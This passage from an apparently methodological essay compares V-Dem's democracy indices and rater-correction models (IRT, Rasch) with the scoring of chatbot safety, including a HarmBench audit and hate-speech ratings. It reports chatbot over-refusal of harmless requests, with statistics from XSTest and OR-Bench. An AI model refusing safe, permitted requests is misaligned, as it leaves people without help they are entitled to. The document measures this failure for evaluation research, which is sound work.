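| Deliberative | Decisions that come out of respectful, reasoned argument | Whether leaders give reasons, respect counterarguments and consult widely |
| Egalitarian | An equal ability to use political rights | Equal protection, equal access to power, and the distribution of resources such as education and health |

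The other two principles are the majoritarian, that a majority must be able to carry out its will, and the consensual, that the majority must not disregard minorities. Coppedge and colleagues could not find a coherent way to measure either in full, so V-Dem publishes indices of only some aspects of them.

Each of the five indices combines answers to many narrow questions. For instance, V-Dem asks experts about vote buying in a country's elections, and a statistical model turns their ratings into a score for that indicator. V-Dem then combines this score with those of seven other expert-rated indicators, including government intimidation and the quality of the voter register, to produce a clean elections index that runs from 0 to 1. It does this with factor analysis, which estimates the single quantity that best accounts for several scores rising and falling together.

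In its list of indices and indicators, V-Dem (2026) reports how much of the variation in each indicator this shared quantity leaves unexplained. The figure is 30 percent for the experts' overall verdict on whether an election was free and fair, but 55 percent for vote buying. Someone who mainly cares about vote buying should therefore look at that indicator rather than the index. V-Dem releases all 531 of its indicators, along with the individual experts' ratings.

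### The formula for electoral democracy

The electoral democracy index has five components, including clean elections, and the two obvious ways to combine them are multiplying and adding. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori held that every defining attribute of a concept is necessary. If so, an index should multiply the components, because universal suffrage does little for people whose government rigs the count. Others think a high score on one attribute can partly make up for a low score on another, so an index should add them. Coppedge and colleagues compare Switzerland before 1971, when women had no federal vote but people could still organize, protest and read independent newspapers, with Italy under Mussolini, where people could do none of these things.

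Coppedge and colleagues found both arguments sound and had no strong reason to prefer either, so they gave the two methods equal weight:

electoral democracy = 0.5 × (officials × elections × association × suffrage × expression) + 0.5 × (officials/8 + elections/4 + association/4 + suffrage/8 + expression/4)

Elected officials and suffrage get half the weight of the other components in the additive part because a country can score highly on them just by having the right formal institutions. V-Dem's codebook gives the same formula and notes that the first five data releases used a different, preliminary one.

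Suppose a country elects all its officials (1.0), scores 0.9 each for clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression, and lets only men vote (0.5). The product is 0.36, the weighted sum is 0.86, and the index, which averages the two, is 0.61. If women get the vote and nothing else changes, the index rises to 0.83. A purely additive index would rise by 0.06, while a purely multiplicative one would double.

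The electoral index also enters the other four. If E is the electoral score and C is the component for, say, deliberation, then:

deliberative democracy = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E^1.585 × C

Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect score for deliberation would get 0.5 overall. They say they arrived at the formula tentatively, after long discussion. A country with perfect deliberation and an electoral score of zero gets 0.25.

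These choices may matter less than they seem to. Coppedge and colleagues tried several other formulas for the electoral index, including pure multiplication, pure addition and one that gave suffrage six times the weight of the other additive terms. The results correlated with the official version at 0.94 to 0.99, mainly because countries that do well on one component tend to do well on the rest. But a high correlation across all countries and years can hide large differences for unusual cases, such as a country that bars women from voting. In *Conceptualization and Measurement*, Munck, Møller and Skaaning cite research that found well-known democracy measures were not interchangeable even though they correlated at 0.85 to 0.92.

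### When the formula picks the winner

The choice of formula for combining component scores matters more when the systems being compared have similar totals but different component scores. Suppose an evaluator scores two chatbots from 0 to 1 on each of three behaviors: refusing dangerous requests, including necessary warnings, and answering safe questions that sound dangerous.

| | Refuses dangerous requests | Includes warnings | Answers safe questions | Mean | Product | Minimum |
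|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.750 | 0.342 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.733 | 0.394 | 0.70 |

Model A has the higher mean, but Model B has the higher product and minimum. B would also rank first if the evaluator followed V-Dem and averaged the mean with the product (0.564 to 0.546). The ranking changes only because the formula for combining the component scores changes. In the mean, A's high scores make up for its reluctance to answer safe questions, while the minimum depends only on each chatbot's worst component.

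Separate scores also let readers work out how much the weights would have to change to reverse the ranking. If the first two components have equal weight, Model A has the higher weighted mean as long as answering safe questions gets less than about 37 percent of the total weight. A hospital that wants a chatbot to explain medicines could use the same table as a company whose chatbot answers the public's questions about chemicals, even though the hospital might well set that weight above 37 percent and the company might set it much lower.

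### One trait or several

Whether a total score makes sense depends partly on what the evaluator thinks it measures. Munck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of index. In one kind, the reflective index, a single underlying trait causes all the indicators. One of their examples measures modernization with nine indicators, including city dwelling, infant mortality, and radios and televisions per person. The indicators move together, so a researcher could drop radios without changing what the index means.

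In a formative index, the indicators make up the concept and need not be correlated. Many countries today have universal suffrage but little real competition for office, while in the past many had competition but let few people vote. Removing suffrage from an index of representative government would change what the index measures. V-Dem uses both approaches. In its factor analysis, it treats vote buying and voter intimidation as signs of one underlying trait, and in its formula, it treats clean elections and suffrage as separate parts of democracy.

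People who publish a safety score often don't make clear whether it measures one tendency or several. If a chatbot's answers reflect a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, the average over many prompts estimates it well, but if they reflect several tendencies, the average depends on how many prompts of each sort the test contains.

### An audit of HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tests the single-tendency reading on HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks. Four of them include prompts that a safe chatbot should refuse. On three of those four, the chatbots averaged pass rates of 92 to 94 percent, which left too little variation to analyze. On the fourth, a set of 400 requests for harmful behavior called HarmBench, they passed 67 percent of the time.

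The audit covered 81 models and 398 of the prompts. Of these prompts, 199 were direct requests, 99 placed the request in a longer context, and 100 asked for copyrighted text. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it the top grade.

They then used item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer an underlying trait from test responses. In a basic version with one trait, the chance that a chatbot passes a prompt is:

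P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the chatbot's overall tendency to refuse, b is how hard the prompt is to pass, and a is how sharply the prompt separates chatbots with a high θ from those with a low θ. In the alternative version, each chatbot has three values of θ, one for direct requests, one for requests in context and one for copyright.

To compare the two models, Stewart and colleagues fitted them to four fifths of the results and had them predict the rest. They repeated this with five different splits. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better, and always predicting a 67 percent chance of passing would score about 0.63.

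The best one-trait model scored 0.322 and the three-trait model scored 0.258, where lower is better. The three-trait model did better on all five splits, and it raised the typical probability given to the true result from about 72 to 77 percent. A model with seven traits, one for each of HarmBench's subject categories, scored very slightly better at 0.255 but needed about 300 more fitted parameters. The audit is good evidence that one trait is too few, but it does not establish the right number.

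Refusing direct requests correlated with refusing requests in context at 0.785, while copyright correlated with these two traits at 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues think copyright's correlations are weaker because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the chatbot memorized it in training.

This raised the possibility that copyright alone explained the result, so Stewart and colleagues removed those prompts and ran a new comparison. Two traits still beat one on every split, but by much less (0.278 to 0.293). They used the basic one-trait model, which allowed a cleaner test of what a second trait adds. But that model had scored only 0.470 on the full set of prompts, far behind the best one-trait version, so the new comparison may overstate the advantage of two traits. There is a strong case for scoring copyright separately and a weaker one for separating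 direct requests from requests in context, and Stewart and colleagues say the result doesn't establish two distinct attributes.

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when test-takers with the same level of the trait respond differently to the same item. The pool contained 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic. When they matched these models on a single refusal score, the two developers' models still differed on 13 prompts. The number fell to 1 when they matched the models on separate scores for direct requests, requests in context and copyright. A second statistical method gave 17 and 2.

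An average could produce such flags when two chatbots have the same total for different reasons. One might be strict about copyright and lax about direct requests, and the other the reverse. They will differ on copyright prompts although their totals match, and an analyst who sees only the totals might conclude that those prompts are unfair to one developer.

The fall from 13 to 1 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The separate scores come from the same prompts being tested, so they can hide real differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched models within the seven subject categories, two prompts about cybercrime still stood out, or four by the second method. Models from the same developer also share training methods, so 32 models provide less evidence than 32 unrelated test-takers would.

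The audit also covers only one benchmark, and its pool of models ends in late 2025. The grades came from language models, which may be biased. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method. They scored a nearly perfect answer the same as a terrible one, and a lower passing threshold might have changed the pattern.

A defender of the single score could reply that it is formative, meaning that it adds up several kinds of bad behavior and isn't meant to measure one trait. Stewart and colleagues accept that such a total can be good enough for ranking overall safety. But its weights then need a justification. In this version of HarmBench, copyright supplies 25 percent of the prompts, chemical and biological harm 14 percent, and harassment 6 percent. A plain average therefore counts copyright violations, such as reciting song lyrics, almost twice as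 heavily as help with chemical and biological weapons, a weighting that probably no one would choose on purpose.

### Other traits that developers score in parts

AI developers already separate some disputed traits. Bai and colleagues collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a model trained to predict one kind of choice did much worse than chance at predicting the other. The replies crowdworkers chose as helpful were often ones they would have rejected as harmful. Asking only which reply was better would have hidden this conflict within each worker's answer.

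*Safe RLHF* also separated helpfulness from harm during training. It trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then made the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. A limit is another kind of aggregation rule. If an evaluator required a score of at least 0.5 for answering safe questions, Model A would fail whatever its other scores were.

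Separate tests now measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts, many of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts that resemble the safe ones. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38 percent of the safe prompts outright, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6 percent. A chatbot that refused everything would earn an Excellent on AILuminate but fail every safe prompt in XSTest.

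In *OR-Bench* (2024), Justin Cui and colleagues compared a larger set of models and found that those which refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. Ranking models by how often they refuse toxic prompts therefore largely ranks them by over-refusal too, and a buyer needs both scores to find the few models that do well on each.

Political bias is at least as disputed as harm. In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI divided it into five axes: dismissing the user's viewpoint, escalating the user's political language, expressing political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully than another, and declining political questions without good reason. Its researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative, and had a language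 model grade the answers on each axis. When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation, and rarely dismissal or unjustified refusal. That finding is more useful to a developer than an overall bias score, because training a chatbot to stop volunteering opinions is different from training it to cover both sides.

### Choosing the components

Scoring components separately still requires choosing a definition, because readers can only weigh the components that the evaluator decided to measure. None of HarmBench's seven subject categories covers needless refusal, so someone who considers refusing the antidepressant question a harm couldn't make it count by reweighting those categories.

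V-Dem's list has similar limits. Coppedge and colleagues would not call a regime without elections democratic in any sense, so the electoral score enters all five indices. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks village assemblies that decide by consensus are the purest form of democracy can't express this view by picking a different V-Dem index. The consensual principle is also one of the two that V-Dem couldn't fully measure. AI evaluators face the same temptation to leave out whatever is hard to score, such as disrespect, which is much harder to score than a missing disclaimer.

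People can dispute the components too. One of OpenAI's axes measures one-sided coverage, but when the question is whether vaccines cause autism, many people would call equal coverage the biased answer. Coppedge and colleagues concede that components, though much easier to define than democracy, still have no authoritative definition. They expect other researchers to take V-Dem's parts apart and reassemble them.

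Munck and colleagues are more optimistic. They doubt that democracy is essentially contested in Gallie's sense, because Joseph Schumpeter and Robert Dahl's work led researchers on democratization to broadly agree on its core meaning. They see a similar pattern with the rule of law. People argue about institutions but largely agree that laws should be public, clear and not retroactive. This is encouraging for the method, but specialists can agree more easily than everyone who uses a chatbot, and harmlessness has no comparable tradition of theory.

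There is little direct evidence that people agree more about components than about overall judgments. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often on helpfulness and on safety than on an overall preference, but they still disagreed on about a third of the comparisons for each component. Safety is itself broad, and people would probably agree more often on a narrower component, such as whether an answer mentions withdrawal.

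### The demand for one number

Some organizations publish scores for components but no total. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, has taken this approach in its Global State of Democracy indices. The Loop's *How to measure democracy* describes how International IDEA combined 116 indicators into separate scores for five attributes of democracy. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government, found existing democracy indicators flawed and also recommended separate measures for different sectors. An aid agency that pays to train judges needs to know whether the courts improved, but an overall democracy score could change for many other reasons.

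A buyer who has to choose one chatbot must still combine the component scores, but she doesn't need to weight them if one model does better on every component. For example, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models did better than its older ones on every axis of political bias, so anyone who accepts those axes should prefer the newer models on this trait.

The more components there are, the less often one chatbot beats another on all of them. If scores on different components were unrelated, one of two chatbots would beat the other on all of them a quarter of the time with three components, and about once in 2,000 comparisons with 12. Real scores are related, so it happens more often than this, but the related components also add the least to a single total.

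If an evaluator publishes only component scores, journalists and purchasing departments may average them into a total themselves. A plain average gives every component equal weight, and the person calculating it may not have considered whether that makes sense. V-Dem publishes its own totals, along with the formula and all the underlying data. An AI evaluator could do the same, and also report how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking.

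## The case for estimating one underlying trait and correcting for the raters

Raters can still use a scale differently when they score components separately. Suppose two people rate how strongly an answer encourages the woman to stop her antidepressant overnight, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (strongly). One gives a 2 to a remark that many people stop without trouble, while the other saves the 2 for outright instructions to stop. If each of them rates a different chatbot, the chatbot with the more lenient rater will look safer than it is.

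An evaluator who corrects for differences between raters assumes that each answer has one true level of harmfulness, which specialists call a latent trait because nobody observes it directly. The evaluator also assumes that each rater perceives that level with some error, then turns the perception into a number by a personal standard. With enough overlapping ratings, a statistical model can estimate the raters' standards and errors, along with the true level for each answer. Unlike the fixed-definition approach, this one doesn't require raters to agree on where a 1 ends and a 2 begins.

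### From a perception to a rating

V-Dem fits a model of this kind to more than 200 of its indicators. One is freedom from political killings, meaning killings of political opponents by the state or its agents without due process of law. Experts choose among five answers:

| Rating | Political killings in that country and year |
|---|---|
| 0 | Systematic, and typically approved by top leaders |
| 1 | Frequent, and top leaders do not work to prevent them |
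| 2 | Occasional, and typically not approved by top leaders |
| 3 | A few isolated cases, not approved by top leaders |
| 4 | None |

Governments hide such killings, so experts can't look up the answer. Experts may rely on different sources, and one may call killings "occasional" that another would call "isolated".

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, begin with what an expert perceives. Let z be the true level of freedom from political killings in one country and year, on a continuous scale. The expert perceives it with an error, e:

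perception = z + e

The typical size of an expert's errors is σ, so a reliable expert has a small σ. The model assumes each expert's errors average to zero.

The expert then converts her perception into one of the five ratings. The model gives each expert four thresholds, the points on the scale where she moves from one rating to the next. She answers k when her perception falls between τ_(k−1), the threshold at the bottom of category k, and τ_k, the one at the top. The lowest and highest categories are open-ended. Because experts have their own thresholds, two who perceive the same level can answer 2 and 3, and five who all answer 3 may still disagree about how safe the government's opponents are.

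These assumptions give the probability of each rating. The perception falls below τ_k whenever the error is smaller than τ_k − z. If F is the cumulative distribution of errors measured in units of σ, usually the normal bell curve, that happens with probability F((τ_k − z)/σ). Subtracting the chance that the perception falls below the bottom of the category leaves the chance that it falls inside:

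Pr(y = k) = F((τ_k − z)/σ) − F((τ_(k−1) − z)/σ)

This model uses item response theory, as the HarmBench audit did. The audit measured a trait of chatbots using prompts that differed in difficulty, while this model measures a trait of countries using ratings from experts who differ in their thresholds and reliability.

Nobody knows any of the quantities on the right-hand side, so a computer searches for combinations of true levels, thresholds and error sizes that would make the experts' ratings likely. V-Dem keeps 1,800 such combinations for each indicator. The published score for a country and year is the median of its 1,800 values of z. Experts with smaller errors have more influence on that score.

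### A strict rater and a lenient rater

A small example shows how raw scores can go wrong. Two raters score harmfulness as 0, 1 or 2, where 2 is the most harmful, and both make errors with a standard deviation of 1. The strict rater's thresholds are 0 and 1, while the lenient rater's are 1 and 2. The strict rater scores Chatbot A's answers, which have a true harmfulness of 0.5. The lenient rater scores Chatbot B's, which are worse, with a true harmfulness of 1.0.

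The strict rater scores an answer from A as 0 with probability F(0 − 0.5), or 31 percent. The other probabilities follow in the same way. The expected score is the probability of a 1 plus twice the probability of a 2.

| Rater and material | True level | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater, Chatbot A | 0.50 | 31% | 38% | 31% | 1.00 |
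| Lenient rater, Chatbot B | 1.00 | 50% | 34% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Strict rater, vignette | 0.75 | 23% | 37% | 40% | 1.17 |
| Lenient rater, vignette | 0.75 | 60% | 30% | 11% | 0.51 |

On raw scores, B looks less harmful than A. Collecting thousands more answers would only make the evaluator more confident of the wrong ranking.

The last two rows show the correction. An anchoring vignette is an invented case that many raters score. Both raters read the same text, so any consistent difference between their scores for it must come from the raters. The strict rater scores A below the vignette (1.00 against 1.17) and the lenient rater scores B above it (0.66 against 0.51), so B must be more harmful than A.

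The evaluator can also use the model to work out how far apart the two chatbots are, without knowing the vignette's true level. The strict rater rates the vignette 0 in 23 percent of cases, which on a bell curve puts it 0.75 above her lower threshold. The lenient rater rates it 0 in about 60 percent of cases, which puts it 0.25 below his. His lower threshold is therefore 1.0 higher than hers. The same method puts A's answers 0.5 above her lower threshold and B's exactly at his, so B's are 0.5 more harmful than A's.

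In real data, a rater normally scores each vignette once, so an evaluator needs several vignettes at different levels and also has to estimate the size of each rater's errors.

### Linking experts who know different countries

V-Dem has the same problem worldwide. Experts on one country typically rate the same century or so of its history, so they are easy to compare. But an expert on Botswana and an expert on Norway may never rate the same case, and many experts justifiably don't want to judge countries they don't know well.

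V-Dem creates overlap in three ways. Bridge coders rate a second country over a long period. Lateral coders rate several other countries for a single year, usually 2012. Since 2016, V-Dem has also asked experts to score vignettes, which require no special knowledge because they describe an imaginary country with no name or date. Its researchers write each vignette to fall near the border between two ratings, where it is most informative about experts' thresholds. In some rounds, almost 80 percent of returning experts have scored them.

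The model spreads this information further through priors, which are assumptions about which values are plausible before the data come in. Under V-Dem's priors, each expert's thresholds cluster around an average for experts on that country, and the country averages cluster around a world average. If a bridge coder for Botswana turns out to be strict, the model also raises its estimate of how strict the other Botswana experts are.

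How far the model spreads the information depends on how tightly the thresholds cluster. Pemstein and colleagues set this tightness after long experimentation and call their choice somewhat arbitrary. Their setting gives a low prior probability to two experts on the same country differing as much as the strict and lenient raters do, but enough shared ratings could still reveal such a gap.

Standards can also differ between generations of experts. V-Dem's historical experts, who cover the years before 1900, also rated 1900 to 1920 so that their scores could be compared with other experts'. Many scored those years higher than the other experts did, probably because they were used to worse governments. Experts who joined later and rated only recent years may have had the opposite problem, so V-Dem now has new recruits rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. Raters trained on chatbots from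 2022 might rate today's too leniently. An evaluator could check for this by mixing some old answers into every new batch.

Choosing between two answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, avoids the threshold problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one can both pick the worse of the two. V-Dem is looking into such comparisons, partly because experts may find it easier to rank two countries than to score them. But a comparison doesn't show whether both answers are acceptable or both terrible.

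### Starting from the average rating

The model also needs a prior for each true level, z. The usual choice is the same bell curve for every country, centered on zero, the middle of the scale. This worked badly for V-Dem. Several northern European countries have had perfect ratings on many indicators since the Second World War, but few of their experts had rated anywhere else, so the model had little evidence of how those ratings compared with other countries' and pulled the scores towards the middle.

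V-Dem instead starts each country and year at its experts' average rating, weighted by each expert's stated confidence and rescaled to match the others. When V-Dem calculates z, this starting point counts about as much as one expert of ordinary reliability.

Pemstein and colleagues compare three methods on political killings in the Netherlands from 1900 to 2014. With simple averages, the margins of error are so wide that those for the Nazi occupation overlap with those for every other period. The model with the usual prior separates the occupation clearly, but pulls the scores for other years towards the middle. The score falls in 2013 and 2014, even though those are the only years in which every expert agreed that there were no political killings. With V-Dem's prior, the occupation still stands out and 2013 and 2014 get the highest score, although with more uncertainty because some experts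 had left.

This prior assumes that experts use the scale in the same way until the data show otherwise. When too few experts connect a country to the rest, the correction is small and the score stays close to an ordinary average. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that V-Dem still lacks enough overlapping ratings to rule out problems in comparing countries.

### Quiet decades and uncertain scores

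An expert who rates Norway a 4 for 60 years in a row has probably made one judgment and applied it to the whole period, which V-Dem's website lets experts do by dragging a rating across the screen. If the model counted 60 separate judgments, it would greatly overestimate the experts' reliability because of their repeated agreement, and its margins of error would be far too small. V-Dem therefore treats any stretch in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. Pemstein and colleagues think this is probably too cautious, since experts may reconsider every decade or so, but they prefer to overstate the uncertainty.

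V-Dem also tried a model in which each year's score depended on the previous year's, but dropped it because it smoothed away sudden changes. All of Germany's experts gave the lowest rating for the years of the Holocaust, but the model's estimates for those years were higher because the country scored well after the war.

A test that sends a chatbot 60 near-identical prompts has much the same problem as the 60 years of Norway. The answers will tend to be alike, so after a rater has judged one, judging the rest adds little information. An evaluator who counts them as 60 independent observations will report too much certainty.

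V-Dem publishes a 68 percent interval with every score. If the model is right, this is the narrowest range that has a 68 percent chance of containing the true value. A 95 percent interval would be about twice as wide. The intervals grow when a case has fewer experts or when the experts disagree more. Cambodia's intervals for political killings often cover three of the five categories, but not during the genocide, when all its experts chose the lowest rating. If the intervals for two years don't overlap, a reader can be fairly confident that something changed between those years.

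### Whether the correction beats an average

Nobody can check these scores against the true level of freedom in Cambodia, but researchers can simulate countries with known levels and experts with various faults, then see which method comes closest. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) did this in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* and found that item response models were more accurate than simple averages when experts differed in reliability and in how they used the scale. The models generally still did well when the experts didn't differ.

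In *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2021) simulated ratings under a wider range of assumptions. When the experts made few errors, the average did about as well as the better models. When errors were large, hierarchical models did better than the average. These models use other experts' ratings to help estimate how each expert rates, as V-Dem's model does through its nested priors. Models without this feature did poorly under most assumptions, as did the median rating. An evaluator with a handful of well-trained raters may therefore gain little from a model, and a badly chosen model could do worse than averaging.

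One limitation of this evidence is that Marquardt and Pemstein both helped to build V-Dem's model. A more important one is that every simulation of this kind assigns each case a true level for the experts to perceive. The results therefore show that the models are good at finding a single trait when there is one, but they can't show that harmlessness is such a trait.

### Measuring hate speech with a Rasch model

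Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to online comments in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They wanted to measure hatefulness on a continuous scale, whereas most earlier projects had sorted comments into hate speech and everything else. A continuous score lets different users choose different cutoffs for what counts as hate speech.

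They first described eight levels, from calls for genocide through violence, dehumanization, hostility and bias to neutral comments, supportive comments and counterspeech, which pushes back against hate. They picked ten example comments for each level and revised the definitions when an example was ambiguous. Then they wrote ten questions about a comment, such as whether it was disrespectful, insulted or dehumanized a group, or called for violence. One of the ten was whether the comment was hate speech.

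Hate speech makes up less than 1 percent of online comments, so a random sample would have contained few examples. The researchers used an early predictive model to find likely ones on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and sampled these heavily. Each crowdworker rated 20 ordinary comments, which three other workers also rated, and six from the reference set. The reference comments served the same purpose as V-Dem's vignettes. Between 500 and 1,200 people rated each one, which linked all the workers in a single network.

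Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, describe the finished collection: 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 people. The model behind it is the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It concerns the choice between two neighboring answers to a question, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

ln(chance of the more hateful answer / chance of the less hateful one) = θ − δ − α − τ

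Here θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is how extreme the question is, α describes the rater, and τ is the extra difficulty of that step up the scale. For a yes-or-no question, τ drops out. Suppose θ is 1.5 and δ is 0.6. A rater with an α of 0 would then say yes 71 percent of the time, and one with an α of 1 a little under half the time.

The researchers call α severity, which can be confusing because a rater with a high α is less likely to see hate. The strict rater in the earlier example would therefore have a low α. In studies that score quality, a severe rater gives low marks, so anyone comparing severity figures from two papers should check the sign first.

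The Rasch model is simpler than V-Dem's. A rater's α moves all the thresholds by the same amount, and the model assumes that every rater responds equally sharply to differences between comments. V-Dem estimates each expert's reliability and gives unreliable ones less weight. A Rasch model has no such weights, so researchers look for raters whose answers don't fit the model and remove them. Kennedy and colleagues accept this restriction because it lets them separate the comments' scores from the particular questions and raters they used. In principle, a later study could use different questions and raters and still report results on the same scale.

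The estimated difficulty of the questions rose in the expected order, from general negative sentiment (−2.62) through dehumanization (0.61) to violence (2.22) and genocide (3.11). This is some evidence of construct validity. The reference comments also got higher average scores at each more hateful level, but the scores barely differed between hostility and dehumanization, or between violence and genocide, so the scale supports fewer distinctions than the theory behind it makes.

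The reliability of the comment scores was 0.94, meaning that, if the model is right, about 94 percent of the variation in them reflects real differences between comments. Yet Sachdeva and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for all ten questions. These results are compatible because alpha treats different answers from a strict rater and a lenient one as disagreement, whereas the Rasch model predicts such differences. Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters don't have to agree with one another, as long as each is consistent.

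Raters agreed more about whether a comment was hate speech than about any of the nine narrower questions. This counts against scoring components separately in the hope that people who disagree about a broad concept will agree about its parts. Part of the gap may come from the response options, though, since the hate speech question had three and the others had five. Agreement was higher on the more factual question of which group a comment was about, with alpha above 0.60 for every type of group except age.

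The high reliability also depends on whose ratings the researchers kept. They removed workers who finished too fast, appeared to be outside the United States or failed to notice obvious targets. They also removed workers with extreme values of α and those whose answers fit the model badly. Sachdeva and colleagues count 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments after these exclusions, which removed about a quarter of the raters. Many of those removed were probably careless, but someone with an unusual but sincere idea of hate could have failed the same tests.

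Recruiting several people to rate every new comment would be expensive, so Kennedy and colleagues also trained language models to predict the corrected scores from the text. The best models' predictions correlated with those scores at about 0.84. An evaluator could train an automatic judge of harmlessness in the same way, and its scores would reflect the corrected scale rather than the habits of the raters who happened to label each answer.

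### Correcting the scores of AI summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a many-facet Rasch model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries, which OpenAI had released from a 2020 study. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models trained in different ways, but also human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

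This version of the model gives each rater individual thresholds as well as a severity, so it can distinguish a harsh rater from one who avoids both ends of the scale. One rater, R10, stood out as doing both.

T5, which was trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of article, had the best raw average of any language model. A model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction for raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. A developer who relied on the raw scores might have picked the wrong training method.

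One reason to doubt the new ranking is that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would lower all the averages by roughly the same amount. Correcting for harshness should therefore hardly change the order. Raters who avoid the ends of the scale could affect the order more, since they lower the best summaries' scores most.

A bigger concern is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources, because a joint model that included the source could not produce stable estimates. The same rater could therefore come out as harsh towards one source and lenient towards another, and some of that estimated harshness may have been a fair opinion of worse summaries. Separate models also don't guarantee that a score of 1 means the same thing for two sources. One of the human-feedback models had already moved from third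 to second in an intermediate analysis that made no correction for raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept. It shows that the choice of statistical model can change which system ranks first, but it is weak evidence about which system is best.

### When raters disagree about which way is up

All these models assume there is one trait and that every rater can tell more of it from less. V-Dem builds the assumption into its equations by not letting an expert's reliability fall below zero. Pemstein and colleagues explain that this requires experts to know "which direction is up", and they consider this requirement reasonable for their questions.

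The assumption can fail for harmlessness. In the earlier example of ten antidepressant answers, Rater A called the dose-reduction schedule harmful and the refusal harmless. Rater B said the reverse because B defined harm differently. Suppose most of the other raters side with A, and the model places the refusal at −1, the schedule at +1 and the line between harmless and harmful at 0. A rater of ordinary reliability, with errors of standard deviation 1, would get each answer "wrong" 16 percent of the time and both wrong 2.5 percent of the time. A rater who guessed at random would get both wrong 25 percent of the time. B's verdicts are therefore about ten times as likely from a guesser as from a rater of ordinary reliability, and after three such pairs they are about 1,000 times as likely.

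V-Dem's model would move B's reliability towards zero, so B's ratings would have little effect on the score. The score would then look precise because the remaining raters agree. If the model allowed negative reliability, it would reverse B's ratings, and B's verdict that the refusal was harmful would count as evidence that it was harmless.

In a more realistic test, B would keep some influence. A and B both thought that urging the woman to stop immediately was harmful, and agreement on clear cases like this would raise B's estimated reliability. B would lose influence as the share of refusals in the test grew. The weight given to a minority view would then depend on the mix of prompts, which the evaluator may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

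Reliability in these models means consistency with the other raters, since nobody can observe the true level. If a psychiatrist objects to a dangerously fast schedule and four crowdworkers see nothing wrong with it, the psychiatrist will look unreliable. V-Dem reduces this risk by recruiting people who know the country they rate. In 2019 Marquardt and three co-authors found that attentive, confident experts who knew the context tended to be more reliable, and that most other traits, including gender, mattered little.

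Vignettes can reveal raters who hold different concepts, but only if the evaluator looks for them. A strict rater and a lenient one will give a set of vignettes different scores but rank them in much the same order, while raters with different concepts will rank them differently. When V-Dem's experts disagree about where a vignette belongs in the order, its researchers treat the vignette as badly written, and they replaced about a fifth of their vignettes for this reason in 2018. That is probably the right diagnosis for a question about political killings. But if raters disagreed about whether a vignette with a refusal was worse than one with a dose schedule, rewriting the vignettes would hide the difference in concepts that the evaluator most needed to know about.

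Advocates of Rasch models would reply that their method includes a safeguard. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which compares language models with the human raters of the hate speech corpus, explains that Rasch researchers should treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the construct, rather than make the model more flexible until it fits. This is good advice, but an evaluator who deletes the raters who don't fit without asking what they meant loses that information.

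Common statistical checks can also miss the problem. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested scores for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and found that they mostly rose and fell together. This suggests that the four scores reflect one trait. But the 15 raters could still have meant different things by quality, because each could be consistent across the four questions while preferring a different kind of summary.

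Even when all raters rank the answers in the same order, correcting for strictness can remove a value judgment. A strict rater may have low thresholds because she thinks people should not have to accept even small risks. After the correction, her ratings help place an answer on the scale, but her view of how much harm is too much no longer counts. Somebody still has to decide where "harmful" begins. V-Dem converts its scores back to the original categories using world-average thresholds, so the labels reflect a typical expert's standards. An evaluator who did the same would be adopting the typical rater's tolerance for harm, and should say so.

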